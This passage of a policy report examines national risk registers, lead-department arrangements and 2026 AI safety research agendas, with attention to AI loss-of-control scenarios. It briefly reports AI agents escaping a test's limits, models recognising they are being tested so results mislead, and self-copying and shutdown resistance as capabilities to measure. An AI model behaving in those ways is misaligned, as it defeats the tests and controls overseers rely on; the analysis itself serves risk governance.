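The January 2025 edition treated AI as a chronic risk. On 20 February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including them. He said that the government kept all the risks under review, and that the science department's own AI risk register covered "the full spectrum of AI risks", including loss-of-control scenarios.

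His answer shows that officials had already identified the risk and described it in some form, but it gave no likelihood or impact for those scenarios, so a reader could not compare them with a pandemic or a power failure. A separate register lets specialists examine AI in more detail than a national list could, but it also makes it easier for ministers to discuss AI and other emergencies in different meetings with different budgets. The government has since reorganised the science department, and by September 2026 the AI minister's responsibilities lay with the Cabinet Office and a combined department for business, innovation, science and trade, as the address on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows.

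The new edition, published in July, still classed AI as a chronic risk. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven additions, including interference in the democratic process, cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and "digital resilience failure", which reflects lessons from the worldwide IT failure of July 2024. The government's guide also names disruption to data infrastructure, disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the national gas network. It omits the attack on police systems, so the two lists together contain eight risks rather than seven. The government removed one risk, disruption to Russian gas supplies.

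None of the eight is a loss-of-control scenario. Since AI was only a chronic risk in the 2025 edition, the public register almost certainly still has no acute entry for it. The internal assessment might have one, because the government does not publish every sensitive risk.

The additions partly answer the earlier criticism. The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber risks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI, and a water company can use such a scenario to plan for an AI-assisted attack. But in that scenario a person chooses the target and uses AI to reach it. If an AI system chose the target itself, investigators would have to look for the cause at the system's developer, and stopping the attack might mean shutting down a service that thousands of businesses use. Plans for an ordinary cyber attack would cover the damaged water supply, but they might not cover how to investigate the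 developer or whether to shut down the service.

The difficulty of putting a credible number on loss of control is a good reason for caution about any score, but it can't fully explain the omission. The House of Lords Library describes theoretical ways in which loss of control could happen but considers both its likelihood and its impact uncertain. Yet the register already includes other events with little or no record behind them, such as a nuclear miscalculation between countries other than the UK and its allies, and disease X, which is by definition a disease that nobody has identified. Officials have evidently been willing to choose a band for these by judgement.

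Officials would also have difficulty choosing a band for loss of control, because the scoring rules were written for hazards, accidents and human attackers. They would look five years ahead if they classed it as an accident, but only two if they classed it as malicious. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would score 2 over five years and 1 over two years. The choice matters because AI is changing quickly enough for the third, fourth and fifth years to contain most of the risk.

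The government already has some material for a scenario. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, has warned that a worst case could involve "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", a warning that a peer quoted in the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI*. That is probably too extreme to count as a reasonable worst case. A smaller incident, in which AI agents break into outside computer systems and resist removal for a week, might qualify. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted in its letter that several of OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026, the month the register came out.

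The government has committed money to AI risks despite the missing entry. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that a £115 million commitment would pay for an AI biosecurity programme and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In late November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). But departments and local emergency planners use the national assessment to write response plans, and because of the omission they have no published scenario for an AI system that acts on its own.

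### The American assessment

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate a special assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The Act, as quoted by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. It therefore defines these risks by the size of the harm, whereas the British method excludes the most unlikely extremes before scoring.

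The 1-in-1,000 event is about six times as likely to happen over 30 years as over the British register's five years. A 30-year assessment can also include a technology that is still ten years away.

RAND (2024) examined six dangers for the Department of Homeland Security: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics (including those that might result from synthetic biology), and supervolcanoes. For each, it described the causes, the main uncertainties, possible ways to reduce the risk, and whether the risk was likely to change over the next decade. It estimated likelihood and consequences only "where feasible", according to the abstract reproduced by the bookseller Menrva Books (2024).

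This format suits AI better than the British matrix does, because RAND could treat AI as a catastrophic risk in its own right, next to nuclear war, without first choosing a probability band. But it also makes the six dangers harder to rank. An official who must divide a fixed budget between pandemics and AI would get more help from two defensible scores than from two descriptions, although a score without evidence would be worse than a description.

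RAND's report was also late, appearing at the end of October 2024 although the Act allowed one year. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* calls the Act a blueprint for this kind of assessment, but argues that no government yet makes a systematic effort to understand global catastrophic risk.

Besides a study, the Act required the Department of Homeland Security to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to federal emergency plans, and to test it in an exercise. In September 2024, members of Congress met with representatives of the emergency agency and RAND to discuss how to carry out the Act, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the advocacy group that hosted the meeting. It is unclear whether the department has since written the strategy or held the exercise.

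The Act requires a new assessment only every ten years, so American officials could wait until the 2030s to revise an account of AI that RAND wrote in 2024. Britain, by contrast, published editions of its register in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and could add an AI scenario to the next one.

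## How governments assign risks to departments

Risk registers list risks without making anyone responsible for managing them. The UK government assigns that responsibility in a separate list, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), which covers 46 types of emergency, from drought to disruption of the armed forces. Nearly every type has a lead government department responsible for planning for it and responding to it.

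### The British model

The Cabinet Office decides which department leads. It usually chooses the one that already makes policy in the area and has the expertise. The Treasury, for example, makes policy on financial services, so it also leads on disruption to them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own leads for devolved matters such as flood defence.

Before an emergency, the lead department has to watch for new risks in its area, develop scenarios (including the reasonable worst case) and estimate their likelihood and impact. It also has to try to prevent the emergency or make it less severe, and to write and test response plans. During the emergency it coordinates central government's response. Afterwards it leads any recovery that needs central direction, such as rebuilding infrastructure. The department's top civil servant answers to the minister for all this, and the minister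 answers to Parliament.

The lead department can change as an emergency develops. In England, the 2023 list assigns flood response to the environment department and flood recovery to the housing department. The lead can also depend on the cause. If a dangerous pathogen escaped from a British workplace, the Health and Safety Executive would lead on prevention and the health department on the response. If somebody released it deliberately, the Home Office would usually lead. A mirror bacterium that infected people in England would therefore have a lead department, although the list was published 16 months before scientists warned about mirror life.

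Most serious emergencies involve several departments. The lead department has to identify the others, make sure each has a clear role, and coordinate their work. For severe storms, the list divides the response by type of damage, with different departments for health, transport, energy, buildings and telecommunications. The Cabinet Office coordinates from the start if the effects are likely to involve several of these departments. For severe space weather, which can disrupt satellites and power grids, the list divides the response among three departments but names no coordinator.

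If it is unclear who should lead in an emergency, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on the choice and coordinates the response until a lead is in place. It also leads in crises that affect the whole system of government and public services. The UK government set out this role in its crisis manual, the Amber Book, in April 2025, drawing on lessons from Covid-19 and other recent crises, according to *The Little Amber Book executive summary*.

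These arrangements apply mainly once an emergency has begun or is close. The list has no similar fallback for prevention, and departments only have to look for new risks "within the areas of responsibility assigned to them". A risk outside every department's area could go unwatched for years, although someone would quickly get the job of responding once it caused an emergency. The Cabinet Office could designate a lead earlier, but only if its officials noticed the gap.

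A department may also be responsible for only a mild version of a risk. The list covers volcanic eruptions "resulting in disrupted air traffic", which the transport department leads on. A very large eruption could also damage harvests around the world. The environment department leads on disruption of England's food supply, but no published entry names a lead for such an eruption as a whole.

### AI on the British list

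None of the 46 entries is for AI, though an unpublished one may exist, because the government left out a few types of emergency for national security reasons. Under the published list, responsibility for an emergency caused by AI would depend on what the AI damaged. Thirteen entries cover disruption to critical sectors from cyber attack, major software failure or other causes. If an AI system shut down an English water company and a group of hospitals, the environment department would lead on the water supply and the health department on the hospitals. No entry covers stopping the AI system or preventing its developer from releasing it.

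Under the Cabinet Office's usual rule, the natural lead on AI in 2023 was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for AI policy. That autumn, shortly after the list came out, DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts. According to the OECD, the team's mission is to identify, assess and prepare for AI risks. The team also maintains the AI risk register that Dan Jarvis cited in his answer to Parliament. It therefore had several of a lead's duties, but the government had not publicly designated DSIT as the lead for AI emergencies.

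In July 2026, the government decided to distribute DSIT's work among other departments (UK Government, *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026). The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026) reports that it also appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. This makes it easier to say who should speak for the government on AI, but it is less clear which department would write and test a plan for an AI emergency. The 2023 list also names DSIT as the lead for telecommunications and most space-based services, so it no longer shows who is responsible for those.

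### The OECD's seven steps

The OECD's study *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* shows how four other countries assign new risks. Its researchers compared Ireland, Israel, Korea and the United States with a seven-step framework, which the OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* describes:

1. Identify emerging risks.
2. Assess them and share the information.
3. Check how ready the government is to manage them, and find the gaps.
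4. Recommend actions and decide which matter most.
5. Run exercises to test preparedness.
6. Write plans that can change as the risk becomes clearer.
7. Carry out the recommendations through normal policy and budgets.

At the seventh step, the researchers looked for an accountable body with the necessary authority and resources, which is very close to the definition of a risk owner. A government that follows the steps in order could therefore run its exercises and write its plans before confirming that it has a risk owner.

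For each step, the researchers rated each country's maturity on a five-level scale. A country at the lowest level, nascent, has taken only initial and mostly reactive measures. A progressing country has some of the measures the step requires, and an established one has all of them and uses them in its normal risk management. A leading country meets the best standard currently possible and measures its performance. A pioneering country is working on methods that may become possible in the medium term.

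### Four ways to assign a new risk

Ireland's system is the most like Britain's. Its government approved the lead department principle in July 2017 as part of a national emergency framework, according to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2021). The framework divides 50 types of emergency among eight departments. The OECD's *Country case study* of Ireland reports that each department must have a plan for every emergency it leads on and a general plan for any other crisis. The lead departments also review emerging risks at each meeting of a government task force, where they can drop a risk, keep watching it or send it for a full assessment.

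This works well when a risk clearly belongs to one department. One interviewee gave the example of a risk that falls under both agriculture and health. The two departments would have to work together, but Ireland has no standard procedure for such cases. The OECD also noticed that Ireland's expert groups look for emerging risks within their own specialisms, and take "emerging" to mean medium or long term. They could therefore miss a danger that spans several fields or develops within days.

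Israel gives ministries less room to say that a risk is someone else's responsibility. Its National Emergency Management Authority (NEMA) combines threat assessments from across government into one ranked list. NEMA has no statutory authority over the ministries, so it takes the list to the cabinet, whose approval makes the list binding on every ministry. The OECD's *Country case study* of Israel quotes an official who called cabinet approval the only way to give the list a legal framework.

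NEMA also writes scenarios, and ministries must plan for these as well as for the risks they have identified themselves, including risks that are not explicitly within their mandates. For example, one Israeli plan covers a nationwide blackout of up to 48 hours and local power cuts of up to three weeks. The energy ministry can use such a scenario to work out what it still needs to provide its target minimum service, while health officials have to consider how to support patients at home.

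Israel's rule avoids long arguments about which ministry owns a risk, and a ministry can start planning for a risk it did not identify itself. But someone at NEMA still has to write the scenario, and one official said that not every scenario is relevant to every ministry. The rule also deals mainly with consequences, so several ministries could have good plans for coping with a disaster without any of them being responsible for preventing it.

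Korea has concentrated on finding risks. After a crowd crush in the Itaewon district of Seoul killed 159 people in October 2022, the government set up a Centre for Risk Identification and Assessment. The centre looks for new hazards twice a year, using police and fire reports, news, data analysis and expert advice. A committee of 16 experts and four officials then ranks them using a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. By October 2024 the process had produced a list of 26 candidate risks.

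In Korea, the interior ministry can assign a "grey area" risk to a particular ministry, and the offices of the president or prime minister may step in if the ministries cannot handle it. The OECD's *Country case study* of Korea found no process that guarantees this.

In the United States, agencies manage the risks in their own fields, and no office in the Department of Homeland Security assesses risks across all the bodies involved in homeland security. New risks often get attention because senior leaders take an interest. After AI became a White House priority, a 2023 executive order gave agencies specific tasks. The OECD's *Country case study* of the United States quotes an official who said that somebody can be given responsibility for a known issue, but that risks with no precedent or no existing authority are a serious challenge. The study's interviews took place in September and October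 2024, before the change of administration, so some details may be out of date.

### Weak links between finding and managing risks

The OECD's ratings show how much better some governments are at finding risks than at doing something about them.

| Step | Ireland | Israel | Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | Leading | Leading | Established to leading | Progressing |
| 2. Assess and share | Established to leading | Leading | Established | Progressing |
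| 3. Find gaps | Established | Established | Established | Progressing to established |
| 4. Recommend | Progressing | Established | Progressing to established | Progressing |
| 5. Exercise | Nascent | Leading | Progressing to established | Progressing |
| 6. Plan | Insufficient data | Established | Progressing to established | Progressing |
| 7. Implement | Progressing | Established | Progressing to established | Progressing |

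Ireland, Israel and Korea all scored higher on the first step than on the last. The United States scored about the same on every step, but in all four countries the OECD found a weak link between identifying risks and managing them. Some Israeli agencies that identify risks told the researchers that their mandates do not cover making full recommendations for dealing with them. Ireland's prime minister's department publishes a respected list of strategic risks but deliberately assigns no owners to them. In the United States, homeland security officials drew up recommendations after the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, but these became a high priority only when Russia invaded Ukraine.

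The finding rests on four countries and 12 interviews: six in Israel, three in Ireland, two in the United States and one group interview in Korea. The study also used documents and a questionnaire, but most interviewees were officials describing their own systems. The ratings are also rough. The OECD's overview rates Israel "leading" or higher in most areas, but the detailed table gives it that rating for only three of the seven steps, so a difference of one level may mean little. Ireland's drop from "leading" on identification to "nascent" on exercises is much harder to explain as an error.

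Most of the risks in the Korean and Israeli studies are also fairly familiar. Korea's published reports cover electric car fires, inland tornadoes and pleasure boat accidents, and the Israeli examples include blackouts and wildfires, so the studies give only indirect evidence about tail risks. But a government that has trouble assigning responsibility for electric car fires will probably find it at least as hard to do so for a disaster that has never happened.

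### When naming a lead is not enough

A lead department may have too little money. This was one of the US emergency agency's problems before Hurricane Katrina, and it can happen in stronger systems too. Israel's energy ministry invests billions of shekels a year in its plans, but other Israeli officials said that limited resources could leave known gaps open. An official at the Meteorological Service, which assesses weather risks, said it was hard to persuade decision-makers to plan for a changing climate. The official said they dislike the advice because they work out what changing the whole system would cost. The OECD could not establish how Israel turns recommendations into matching budgets.

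Some leads have a duty but cannot make anyone comply. Korea's interior ministry contacts agencies every six months about the recommendations in its risk reports. These follow-ups are not compulsory, but they have influenced some regulations. Britain's list is a policy document, so naming a department in it does not give that department new legal powers. A lead for AI could start writing plans immediately, but it might need legislation before it could order a company to shut down a system. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views on a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the legal framework for responding to crises. That review would be one opportunity to consider such powers.

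Plans can also go untested. Ireland's answers to the OECD's questionnaire suggested that it might hold regular exercises on emerging risks, but a senior official did not know of any and asked, "How do you exercise an emerging risk?" One way is for officials to sit around a table and imagine that a private laboratory is about to create a mirror cell, then work out who would call the laboratory and what power they would have to stop it. This would cost very little and could show within an afternoon that nobody has the authority. American agencies hold exercises on cyber attacks and space weather, but the OECD found none that tested how officials would respond to an emerging risk before it did any damage.

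Finally, there may be nobody checking whether the lead department is doing its job. An Irish official told the OECD that the centre of government does not "have reach inside in the departments" to see who is forecasting emerging risks or how expert they are. Ireland plans stricter checks on companies and other bodies that run essential services. Designated authorities will assess whether these operators comply and take enforcement action if they do not, under a strategy reported in the Irish Examiner's *Government begins project to raise resilience of State services to disasters*. In Britain, Parliament can question the responsible minister, but it needs a clear standard to judge the answers against. In its *Module 1 Implementation Update UKG UK COVID 19 Inquiry Response*, the UK Government promised to publish one by the end of 2025, as "Expectations" for lead departments at every stage from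 identifying a risk to recovering from an emergency.

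## How research agendas identify knowledge gaps and set priorities

A department that takes on a new risk soon finds unanswered questions. There usually isn't enough money to study them all, so researchers and funders publish research agendas, which list the questions they think should come first. For a familiar hazard such as flooding, many of the questions come from past disasters. A tail risk has few or no past events to learn from, so its agenda depends heavily on how researchers and funders look for questions and choose among them.

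### Finding the questions

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of new risks or opportunities. Korea scans for new hazards twice a year. Conservation biologists have used the method for longer, and the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland and his colleagues have published a scan of emerging issues every year since 2010. Participants suggest little-known issues, score them, discuss the leading ones and score again, which leaves about 15. They draw on scattered reports and informed hunches to produce a list of issues to watch, usually without probabilities.

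After ten years, Sutherland's group reviewed its first list of 15 issues. It judged that five, including microplastic pollution, had grown in importance and that three had not emerged. That is a respectable record for an inexpensive exercise. But reviewing the list doesn't reveal dangers that nobody suggested, and ten years is too short to judge a warning about a tail risk, because even a correct warning would usually look like a false alarm over that period.

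A research-question exercise starts from what people want to know. In 2006, Sutherland and colleagues published 100 ecological questions that mattered to British policy. They consulted at least 654 policymakers and academics, collected 1,003 questions, and cut the list to 100 at a two-day workshop, where representatives of policy organisations decided which questions to keep. The final list therefore contained questions that people outside universities wanted answered. However, the policy representatives preferred broad questions, while scientists are usually better at answering narrow ones.

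Voting also works against tail risks. If one participant in 30 knows about an obscure danger, the group will probably drop it for something that all 30 find fairly interesting. The majority will usually be right, but organisers could keep a few places on the agenda for questions that one or two people rate very highly, and ask those people to explain why.

In an evidence review, reviewers collect the published studies on a subject, judge their quality, and report what the studies establish and where they conflict. This works well only for subjects that researchers have already studied. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on managing risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It warns that an area may have few listed problems because nobody yet understands it well enough to identify them.

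### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

A workshop vote doesn't show why one question beat another. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, often rank problems by three explicit criteria. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, neglectedness is how little other people already spend on it, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the same movement, defines the three so that they multiply together:

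The good done by an extra dollar spent on a problem equals the product of three factors. The first is how much good is done for each percent of the problem solved, the second is what percent of the problem is solved for each percent increase in resources, and the third is the percent by which an extra dollar increases those resources.

An extra $1 million adds 10% to the budget of a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1% to that of a field that spends $1 billion. If the two fields work on equally important problems, and the same percentage increase in spending produces equal progress on each, the money does 100 times as much good in the smaller field.

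How neglected a problem looks depends on where one draws the boundary of its field. Research on mirror bacteria looks almost unfunded as a separate field, but fairly well funded as part of biosecurity. A problem may also be neglected because capable people have tried it and given up, in which case a high neglectedness score suggests low tractability. For tail risks, importance depends on expected loss, so any error in the estimated probability also affects the estimate of importance. The criteria also compare whole problems, so a donor who has chosen a problem still has to decide whether a particular study would change what anybody does.

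### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from resolving an uncertainty before making it. For a study that would settle the question completely, it is

E[best outcome knowing the truth] − best expected outcome now,

where E[ ] means the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $2,000 million that has a 1% chance of happening. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $20 million, so somebody who has to decide now should pay the $10 million. Somebody who knew the truth would pay it only in the 1% of cases where the disaster was coming, at an average cost of

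0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

Perfect information is therefore worth 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, or $9.9 million, almost as much as the precaution itself costs.

The answer changes with the probability, but less than one might expect (all costs in millions of dollars):

| Chance of disaster | Doing nothing | Acting blind | Acting only when needed | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
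| 0.5% | 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 9.95 |
| 1% | 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 200 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Research into a risk is worth about the same whether the estimated chance is 0.5% or 10%, so people who disagree widely about the probability of a tail risk may still agree that it is worth investigating. The research is also never worth more than the precaution would cost. If a precaution is cheap, it makes more sense to take it than to study whether to take it. Research is worth most when the precaution is expensive, as it would be if an AI company had to hold back a new model for six months.

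Real studies make mistakes. Imagine a test that catches four real dangers in five and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. Somebody who took the precaution only after an alarm would pay for it about 5.75% of the time, and would miss a real disaster 0.2% of the time:

0.0575 × 10 + 0.002 × 2,000 ≈ 4.6.

The test is worth about 10 − 4.6 = 5.4, a little over half as much as perfect information. If it caught only half of the real dangers, relying on it would give an expected loss of about 10.5, which is worse than the 10 expected without it. The test would then be worth nothing, because a sensible decision-maker would take the precaution whatever it showed.

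All of this assumes that somebody will act on the findings. If no one is responsible for a risk and nobody would pay the $10 million whatever a study found, the expected loss is $20 million with or without the study. Research can sometimes prompt action, as when biologists read the evidence on mirror life and gave up their own projects, but a funder has to allow for the chance that it won't. If perfect information had a 10% chance of getting someone to act when needed, the study would be worth about $2 million.

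### Three AI agendas from 2026

Three documents on AI from 2026 combine these methods in different ways. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, summarised for governments the evidence on general-purpose AI. Ziosi and colleagues published their list of open problems the same month. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July, set out the priorities from a conference in Singapore.

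| | Bengio and colleagues | Ziosi and colleagues | Casper and Mindermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Evidence review | Literature review, following the stages of ISO 31000 | Draft agenda, revised before and after a conference |
| People | Over 30 writers, with guidance from over 100 experts | 29 authors | Over 100 participants from 13 countries |
| Output | State of the evidence, with no specific policy recommendations | Open problems, each with a type and a list of actors | Priorities for technical research |

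The evidence review had the most elaborate checks. Outside specialists read early drafts, then senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations read a combined draft. The writers kept full discretion over the text. They aimed to help with what they call the evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

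The Singapore agenda began as a synthesis of the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities. A 14-member steering committee and the conference participants then commented on it over several rounds. Casper and Mindermann looked for broad agreement rather than a single ranking, and they acknowledge that the contributors disagree about which priorities matter most. Without a ranking, the agenda is less useful to a funder who can afford only one project. However, the priorities are grouped under seven policy areas, from cyber attacks to child safety, so an official can find the relevant ones.

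All three documents identify testing as a weak point. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Casper and Mindermann cite Apollo Research, an outside testing group, which found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 model often remarked that it was probably in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of the model's real tendencies. Ordinary tests are also limited, because a model might behave worse than anything testers find.

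In the earlier example, a test that missed half of the real dangers was worth nothing, while one that missed a fifth was worth $5.4 million. Nobody knows how often current AI tests miss the most serious dangers, so research that measured or reduced that rate could be very valuable. The results would have to come before a company releases a model, because the company can't recall the model once people have downloaded it.

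Ziosi and colleagues found a more basic gap in how AI companies decide that a risk is small enough. Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said extra safeguards apply. These thresholds show that harm is possible but give little indication of how likely it is.

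Some developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with a competitor's model or their own previous one. If each model added 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase would look small, but after ten releases the risk would be about 2.6 times as high.

### What the agendas offer on rare and severe outcomes

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. They also report that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An evidence review can describe such a disagreement accurately, but can't settle it without the necessary evidence.

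Of the three, Ziosi and colleagues deal most directly with the lack of precedent. One of their open problems is how to identify AI disasters that have never happened. Databases of past AI incidents are a poor guide, partly because people report the incidents that attract attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Another open problem is how to model improbable but severe risks when there is little or no data. Analysts may have to ask experts for estimates, but researchers have barely studied how well this works for frontier AI.

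Casper and Mindermann call the assessment of loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", but they say researchers can make it more concrete by measuring the separate abilities that an AI system would need, such as copying itself to other computers or resisting shutdown. This is similar to breaking the mirror-life disaster into stages. Existing experiments give early evidence about particular abilities, but Casper and Mindermann note that these experiments don't show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries have structured methods for combining such evidence, but AI developers don't yet use them widely.

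The Singapore agenda also covers the automation of AI research, which could cause sudden change. AI companies now use their own models throughout their research, including to build new models and to check the safety of existing ones. Casper and Mindermann want researchers to find out how plausible and how close an "intelligence explosion" is, in which AI systems speed up AI research faster than society can manage. They note that even basic measures of how far companies have automated their research still need work. Some of these, such as how a company divides research effort between people and AI, would be relatively cheap to collect. The information could be valuable because it would inform decisions about very expensive precautions, including slowing down a major project.

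Setting priorities by urgency can push research on rare, severe risks down the list. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) sorts AI risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgent but local harms call for a rapid response. Urgent harms that could spread widely and be hard to reverse call for risk assessment before release and preparations to intervene afterwards. Less urgent situations get long-term monitoring or routine management. This is sensible for problems that grow visibly, but a sudden jump in AI capability might seem less urgent until shortly before it happened, leaving little time for research. The report advises reviewing priorities regularly, which helps only if the reviews are frequent enough to catch such a change.

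### Who is supposed to do the research

Ziosi and colleagues list suitable actors for every open problem. For disasters without precedent, the list includes developers' safety teams, maintainers of incident databases, security experts, researchers who study the future of AI, intergovernmental bodies and regulators. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, appear in almost every list for risk planning, identification and analysis.

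A funder can use a list like this to decide whom to approach. But the list doesn't create a risk owner, because an actor can be well placed to study a problem without having the duty or the money to do so. Each of the six kinds of actor can also assume that another will start, which is the problem of many hands again. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately leave solutions to the people closest to each problem, so they can't fairly be blamed for this. Casper and Mindermann don't assign the priorities they list for policymakers to any organisation, and Bengio and colleagues make no specific recommendations. All three documents could fully meet their aims without anyone starting the work.

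Sometimes the knowledge needed to prevent harm already exists. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that researchers had predicted some prominent ones years earlier. In those cases, further research had little value, and companies needed a reason to use what researchers already knew. This point is harder to apply to a sudden jump in capability, where some of the safeguards don't exist yet, but it is a good reason to ask what the user of any proposed study would do differently because of it.

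### How much money goes to such research

The clearest funding figures are for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

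More than 800 teams applied, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the fund spent the whole £27 million on them, the average grant was £450,000. At that rate, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about another £18 million. Some of them may have been poor, but the figure suggests that the field could have used more money in 2026 without waiting for new researchers to train.

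AISI's grant programme didn't get another round. In February, AISI expected to reopen applications that summer, but by August AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants, and its separate Challenge Fund makes smaller awards of £50,000 to £200,000. Questions about rare events often take many years to study, and a research team can't plan that work around funding that may not return.

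Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) The UK's Alignment Project is roughly three times as large, though the two sums don't cover the same period. Both are far smaller than commercial spending. Casper and Mindermann expect investment in AI in 2026 to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, or several hundred billion dollars. The Alignment Project's funding is less than 0.01% of that.

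These figures don't add up to a total for research on AI tail risks. Some alignment research deals with everyday failures, and the fund doesn't cover most research on other severe dangers, such as AI-assisted biological attacks. Companies also do their own safety research. The British government's separate £115 million commitment on AI risks is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

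Estimating the value of information is a better way to judge how much research is enough than comparing safety spending with commercial spending. If each life is valued at $5 million, as before, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $5 trillion. Research costing £27 million (about $36 million) would pay for itself if it cut the probability of that disaster by about 1 in 140,000. The same calculation would justify research on almost any imagined catastrophe, so a project's supporters should also be able to describe a decision that the results might change.

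AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. Actionability comes closest to a test of whether someone could use the results. The government's own use of the research is less clear. On 5 March Narayan, then a junior science minister, answered a parliamentary question from February about the mechanisms in place to coordinate preparedness across government for loss of control. He described AISI's research and the Alignment Project but named no coordinating mechanism. Better alignment methods might make loss of control less likely, but they wouldn't establish what a health department and an energy department should each do if it happened.

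### Who is in the room

The most common objection to research agendas is that they reflect the interests of whoever wrote them. There is some evidence for this in the AI documents. Stephen Casper and Malcolm Murray are listed in all three, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and sat on the steering committee in Singapore. The Singapore agenda also used the report as a starting point. The three documents may well be right that testing is weak, but their agreement is closer to one informed opinion than to three independent confirmations.

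The contributors in Singapore also included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Casper and Mindermann left policy research out of their scope, but they wrote that technical solutions alone would be far from sufficient and would need strong policies alongside them. A developer might prefer an agenda that calls for more research to one that calls for restrictions, but one wouldn't expect that statement in a document that companies had shaped to avoid regulation.

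The best argument for letting specialists set the agenda is that they know things other people don't. For example, outsiders can't easily find out how companies use unreleased models, and an agenda that ignored this would be worse. Readers can also judge a proposed question on its merits, whoever wrote it. A larger group, the 272 experts in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lends some support by also putting weapons, cyber attacks and dangerous AI capabilities among the most important risks, but they are still AI experts and could share the same blind spots.

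This reply is more convincing for the questions on a list than for those missing from it. Casper and Mindermann admit that they wrote in English and that their contributors represent only some parts of the world. For tail risks, it may matter more that the contributors' affiliations include AI safety institutes, technology ministries and digital regulators, but no national emergency-planning agency. An emergency planner might have asked how long a hospital could work without its software, or who has the authority to order a data centre to shut down.

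Organisers could test how much an agenda depends on who is invited by giving the same background material to two panels, one of AI specialists and one that included emergency planners, insurers and engineers from other dangerous industries. If both panels chose much the same questions, the objection to who was invited would be much weaker. Any questions that only one panel chose would be useful candidates for the next agenda.

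## Measuring which AI risks are covered and who is held responsible

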